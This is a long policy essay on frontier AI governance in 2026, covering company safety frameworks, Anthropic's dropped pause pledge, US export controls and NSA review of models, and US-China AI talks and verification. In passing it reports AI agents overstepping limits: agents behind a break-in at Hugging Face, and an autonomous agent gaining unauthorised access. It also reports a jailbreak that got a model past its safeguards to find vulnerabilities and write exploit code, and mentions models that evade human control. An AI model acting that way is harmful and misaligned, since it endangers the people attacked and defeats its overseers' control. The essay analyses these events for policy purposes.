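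At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies made a further set of commitments, and twelve of them later published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure the companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and a young industry was likely to score poorly on criteria adapted from older ones.

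A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between best practice and the median was widest for governance, at 75 percent against 20 percent. It's hard to blame that gap on competition, because the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and appointing one costs much less than delaying a model.

Rivalry is easier to see in other parts of the frameworks, where several companies measured their risks relative to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could allow standards to fall across the industry. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment.

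In July, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the newest ratings in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

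These grades are expert opinions, and some of the experts are also campaigners. David Krueger, for example, founded a nonprofit that warns about AI and later signed a public statement against Anthropic. The index's factual findings matter more. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Competition is likely to strain these pledges more than any others, because pausing gives rivals time to catch up.

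### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. When someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, he answered, "I think so." Both men insisted that they couldn't slow down alone. Chief executives have an interest in believing this, but it is also what the race model predicts.

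A month later, Anthropic changed its policy on the same grounds. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

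Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a blog post. Its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them. The US government had meanwhile become more interested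 in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers wasn't currently possible.

The old policy also gave a company a reason to conclude that its model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant it had to pause. OpenAI faced a similar question after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have met OpenAI's definition of a Critical capability, the level at which it had pledged to pause. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and Astra later became the first model it rated Critical.

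Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and replaced the promise to pause with three commitments that depended on its competitors:

- If it had a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, but only while it still believed it had a significant lead.
- If it had strong evidence that all its closest competitors could make a strong case of this kind, it would match them, and delay until it did.
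- If a competitor had a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to do so, but wouldn't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where safety increases with the size of the lead. None of the three commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race is most dangerous.

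GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or argue its way around. It also credited Anthropic with publishing more about its risks and safety goals, but warned that other companies might follow Anthropic in weakening their pledges without becoming as open. The July index can't show whether that happened, because it doesn't establish why the other three companies weakened their pledges. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

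If the problem is collective, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and it has done some of this. In June it said that the world should have the option of a pause, which would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It admitted that enforcement would be hard, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Futurism's *Anthropic Scared, Calls for Global Freeze on AI Advances* objected that a freeze would preserve Anthropic's own lead. It probably would, though almost any pause favours whoever is ahead when it starts.

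*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, as well as campaigners for a pause and people who want AI to advance faster. At least 80 prominent people had signed at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

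The charge about racing is well supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" is an unfair description of that change. The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the statement, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

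### Reputation, customers, insurers and staff

Companies also have reasons for caution that a simple race model omits. An accident could ruin a company's reputation and drive away its customers. Insurers could charge careless companies more, and worried staff could leave. Evidence that these pressures make companies more cautious is mixed.

Reputation does seem to have some effect on companies' safeguards. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safeguards are practical and others feel pressure to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first safety framework within months, and some companies later added filters to block help with biological weapons. Public ratings may also help, especially where a company's reputation affects hiring or its dealings with regulators. But the Future of Life Institute has graded companies since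 2024, and four of them weakened their pause pledges anyway. Several published fuller frameworks over the same period, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU may explain much of this.

Customers sometimes push companies to loosen their limits. In an October reply to his critics, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their looser ones. He also thinks that holding back the Mythos models, which Anthropic first had in February, probably used up much of a several-month lead. This is his own account, but if it is right, Anthropic made real sacrifices and the market didn't reward it for them. That isn't surprising, because the buyers of a model usually aren't the people an accident would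 hurt.

Insurers have a similar limitation because they charge only for losses their customer would have to pay. In the worked example, an insurer would count the $10 billion the company would have to pay and ignore the other $90 billion. Insurance could restrain AI companies much more if the law made those companies liable for the full harm. There is little public evidence that it restrains them now.

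Staff know more than customers or insurers, and some have spoken out. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The July letter on pacing AI development had 1,134 signatories by the end of that month, including 533 who worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. But they were appealing to the US government, which suggests they didn't expect to slow their employers down by themselves.

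Many of these employees also have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors, is supposed to protect the company's mission from financial pressure. But the seven co-founders, whose stakes are each worth more than $20 billion, can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could join forces against the trust and neutralise its powers.

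## Control by a single great power

A government with jurisdiction over an AI company can hold back a model without the consent of the company's founders, staff or shareholders. The United States is best placed to do this because most of the leading companies are American. In June 2026 it imposed what several accounts call the first export controls on specific AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide within hours.

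### How Washington withdrew two models

On 21 May, President Trump postponed signing an executive order that would have set up a voluntary process for giving the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. He said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him shortly beforehand, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

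Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days, cut from 90 in the earlier version, before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

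Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

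The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as Sacks gave it. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could have made a cyber weapon work, and the administration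 turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government's claim was much harder to check because the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out.

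On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The government gained from the 18 days of controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to government testers and supply computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Breaking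 these promises therefore carries a serious penalty, unlike breaking those in the White House Accord.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies and said it hoped to release the model broadly within weeks.

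OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Although OpenAI could legally have refused, doing so would have been a considerable risk because the government had just forced a rival to withdraw two models overnight.

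In July, a White House official denied that the government approved or rejected model releases. The official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. This seems to conflict with a later report by VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unnamed models. VandeHei compared the NSA's work to "a secret regulatory regime".

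The administration completed its review framework in August but kept it classified. Leaked details reported in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) suggest that companies place new models in secure environments for review and limit their own employees' use of them for 30 days. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Without a list of participants, the public can't tell whether a newly released model has been through the review.

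### Is using a model through the cloud an export?

Export controls are rules about what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department normally announces a new control publicly and invites comments. It can act faster by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions. Commerce had used these letters to block sales to China of advanced chips, which are physical products that cross a border.

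A cloud model doesn't cross a border in the same way, because its trained parameters, or weights, stay on Anthropic's servers. A user in Paris can send a question and receive an answer but never gets a copy of the model. The government therefore had to treat access to the model as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which the press obtained and published on 16 June. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't explain in the letter what military-intelligence use the models would serve. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law fits frontier AI more naturally, but it leaves open whether using a model is an export.

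For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to one of them, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as a release. In 2016, Commerce explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Commerce has also classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

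Commerce could answer that a determined user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should count for models but not for ordinary software.

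Commerce also has a narrower argument, which Rozenshtein sets out. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could therefore be an export if it contained working attack code. But Commerce restricted all access to the two models, including for unrelated tasks such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about this.

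Congress seems to have doubted that the existing law went this far. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House acted because the controls had not traditionally covered software that people use over the internet. He called the order's legal basis plausible three days after Anthropic received it, before the letter was public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, judged the legal basis novel and uncertain, which seems the better assessment. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the judges may never have to decide.

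### Why some oversight may need a spy agency

The best case for control by a single great power came from cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. But Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were privately telling the government about faster progress. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't broken the encryption that protects the internet but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

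The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research. It wanted any further work to go through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that there had been a new and valid discovery but that it posed no immediate danger.

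In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. But they appeared to be continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they argued. They had, however, restricted internal access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

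An ordinary regulator would probably have struggled to handle this well. A public hearing on the weaknesses would have helped attackers find them. The NSA could receive the details in secret, compare them with its own classified knowledge and warn others without revealing the method. On 2 December, US security agencies called for faster upgrades to newer encryption standards, which the discoveries don't affect. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

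Intelligence agencies can also run tests that nobody else can. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him about an authorised test of Mythos on government networks. In Warner's account, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The account is second-hand, and the NSA has not publicly confirmed it. If it is roughly right, the government had strong reasons to worry about who could use the model, and few outside auditors could have discovered them.

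The NSA is also the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for weaknesses and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, according to VandeHei. When a dangerous model is already on sale, a government that waits for a new regulator to build the same skills may act too late.

These arguments justify only some of the secrecy. If Anthropic's tests were right, any attacker could have got the same results from other models, so the Amazon technique was much less sensitive than a flaw in the world's encryption. Officials could have told Anthropic in writing what they wanted it to fix. Where they can't publish their reasons, a judge could review them in private. The United States has had a secret court for surveillance requests since 1978, although it usually hears only the government's side.

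### Who can object

Executive control is strongest at getting information and forcing changes. It is weaker at setting a standard, partly because the benchmark in the June order covers only hacking. A model that helped people make biological weapons, or tended to evade human control, could still score low on it. The review also happens shortly before release, so it could miss accidents during earlier internal tests.

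The standard behind the June controls was even less clear. Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all frontier releases, because nobody knows how to prevent all jailbreaks. If officials had a higher threshold in mind, they didn't publish it, so other companies couldn't tell from the case what would get their own models suspended.

A secret standard also makes favouritism hard to rule out. In February the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban on Claude. When the government imposed the export controls in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly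 had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that officials weren't simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon. But officials sent OpenAI a request before launch, while they sent Anthropic an order three days after launch. They may have treated the companies differently because Fable 5 was more dangerous, because they had learned from the first case or because they disliked Anthropic. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which.

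Görgen also criticises the choice of an intelligence agency over civilian scientists to do the testing. The NSA is very capable, but it isn't a neutral judge of every danger. An agency that breaks codes may want to keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use, while everyone who depends on the code wants it fixed. To its credit, the NSA urged people to upgrade in December, but the public can't know whether it would always do so.

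A national government also puts its own country's security first. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A foreign hospital or bank that used the model to find security flaws in its own software had to wait, even if it was in an allied country and nobody suspected it of wrongdoing.

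Foreign users had almost no way to object. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so a customer in Canada could not apply for a licence or appeal a decision. The voluntary review offers foreign users no more protection, because the June order creates no rights enforceable against the US government. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, but they matter more when an order affects a service used around the world. Allied governments had no formal say either, which is one argument for middle powers to pool their influence.

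Anthropic complied with the June order but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined procedure. Such legislation could keep much of the executive's speed while letting companies contest its decisions.

### Models that Washington can't switch off

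Even a fair and well-run American system would cover only part of the technology. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings in Anthropic's tests. In this respect the controls hindered defenders more than attackers, because for 18 days a European security team couldn't use Fable 5, while an attacker could still use Kimi to find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit.

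The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. An inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers, but can't count the copies of an open-weight model. The August framework reportedly exempts open-source models from review, so it doesn't address this problem. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters there was "still a question mark" over how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

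The American lead is also small. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models in independent benchmarks and reportedly beat them in some tests, according to Reporter.gr. If the lead stays this small, Washington can't keep a new ability away from most of the world for long by restricting American companies. A 30-day delay before each release would use up part of the lead. Sacks, who had defended the June controls, called Kimi K3 worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI if it had too much bureaucracy.

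Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to what Washington can achieve, because a Chinese model could score well overall and still be further behind in hacking. Delaying a release also doesn't stop American companies from working on the next model.

Even a short lead can be valuable if defenders use it well. Companies in Project Glasswing can repair their software, and governments can start replacing vulnerable encryption. But many organisations won't finish such work in time, and the next model will bring new weaknesses to fix. Washington would need Beijing's cooperation to hold back the Chinese models as well.

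## An agreement between the United States and China

Together, the United States and China could restrain most frontier AI development, because most of it happens in companies that one of the two governments can regulate. The two countries had nearly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while Europe had 5 percent, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The leading models also come mainly from the two countries, although the French company Mistral has come close at lower cost. A deal between two governments would also avoid the long negotiations that a treaty among dozens of states requires.

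The two governments disagree about how far ahead the United States is in AI. In September President Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 had trailed by much less in July's benchmarks. A small lead gives Washington a reason to want Chinese restraint, but also encourages Beijing to keep racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

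### What is in writing and what officials said

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about US technology restrictions, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*.

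The current talks, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and each government published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would be held by November and the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry included the dialogue and the channel in an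 eight-point consensus, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026).

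| Subject | US position and where it appeared | Chinese position and where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry's eight-point consensus |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry's eight-point consensus |
| The name "super intelligence" | Agreed, according to the fact sheet | The ministry "respects" the US wording |
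| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent on television | Official account of Shenzhen supports human control of AI but names no military limits |

The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons was narrower than the one Bessent described, but it had a published text. The new pledge has none, so nobody can tell what it requires. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

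After Shenzhen, Trump went further than Bessent. He announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He gave no details and said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In September he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The remarks show he is willing to talk, but they commit neither country to anything.

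It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 1 December, UDN reported a long statement in which China's Commerce Ministry attacked US technology policy. The statement did not mention the round, but the ministry was responding to an American warning to investors, so the omission proves little. The farm talks are better documented. Officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry described the meeting a day later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

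Before the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Abiri (2026) went further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, arguing that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Sharing methods would help testers in both countries, but neither government would have a commitment to enforce unless the two agreed on requirements.

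### Making the incident channel work

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at talks before the summit. But the White House fact sheet did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody knew what each side would have to tell the other.

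Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would depend on each government first requiring its leading AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo thought the work would probably require technical staff. He suggested that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

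The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and even then no federal law required the company to tell the government. If the victim had been in Shanghai, the White House would have had nothing to send through the channel during the attack. It could still have helped Chinese investigators work out afterwards who was responsible.

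The US and Chinese militaries already have written rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and officials met in Shanghai in November to review how each side had followed them over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel could copy this arrangement fairly easily, with a list of reportable incidents and an annual meeting to review them.

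### When cheating pays

A channel for discussing AI incidents needs little trust, because both countries usually gain from avoiding a misunderstanding. An agreement to limit AI is harder, because each country might gain by breaking it. It needs a defined limit, a way to detect breaches, a way to confirm them to the other side's satisfaction, and a penalty.

A simple model shows how detection and penalties fit together. Suppose that secret cheating is worth *G* to a country, and that it loses *L* if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the deal. Let *p* be the chance that the other side catches it. The country expects to gain (1 − *p*)*G* by cheating and to lose *pL*, so it does better by keeping the deal when

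(1 − *p*)*G* < *pL*.

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *G* < *p*(*G* + *L*), so *p* must be greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the chance of detection must exceed 10/15, or two thirds.

The formula assumes that a country caught cheating loses whatever it hoped to gain. This is reasonable if the other side finds a half-built data centre and gets it closed, but less so if the country has already trained a powerful model, because it can accept the penalty and keep the model. The country then gains *G* whether or not it is caught, and the deal holds only if *pL* is greater than *G*. The table keeps *G* at 10 and varies the penalty.

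| Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection must exceed, if the cheat loses its gain | Chance of detection must exceed, if the cheat keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | No chance is high enough |
| 10 | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 40 | 20% | 25% |

Early detection is therefore worth much more than late detection. Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one. If each inspection independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a breach, three inspections have a 66 percent chance and four have a 76 percent chance. But inspectors have to complete all four before the secret project is finished.

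Punishing a breach would also be a problem. Washington's most obvious penalty would be to cut off advanced chips, but it already restricts them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The more Washington restricts chips before a deal, the less it can add in response to a breach. It could restore the threat by relaxing some controls in return for limits on AI, but many officials would see that as helping a rival.

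Fear can also break a deal, even if neither country wants to cheat. A country that thinks the other may be secretly training a forbidden model may start training its own as insurance. Verification therefore has to show each country that the other is complying, as well as catch cheating.

### What inspectors could check today

How easily one country can check on another depends on what they agree to limit. A cap on the computing used in training is among the more practical options, because very large training runs need large facilities. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take roughly 30,000 chips more than three months (2.9 million chip-days), assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. Satellites can usually spot a building that holds that many chips, along with its power lines and cooling equipment.

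But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions for customers. Inspectors would need to look at what the machines are doing, and those machines hold the operator's most valuable secrets. A developer could also split a training run between several sites, and better methods would eventually let developers train a dangerous model with less computing than the cap allows.

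Counting chips is getting harder as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). If neither Nvidia nor the US government can track all of these chips, Nvidia's sales records are a weak basis for a treaty. Those records will also cover less of China's computing over time. Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

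A limit on releases would be easier to check. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test its hacking ability without permission. Chinese officials can test an American model once they have access to it, though they can't examine its parameters. Both governments could therefore monitor fairly easily a promise not to publish models above an agreed level of hacking ability. But they would detect a violation only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. The promise also wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, like those behind the July attack.

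A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is probably the hardest to check. A strike that a commander approved looks the same from outside as one that software ordered, and a military could add or remove the approval step with a software update.

Both countries have strong reasons to refuse close inspection. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. An inspector who saw how American companies train their models could also take the methods home, and Trump said in September that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

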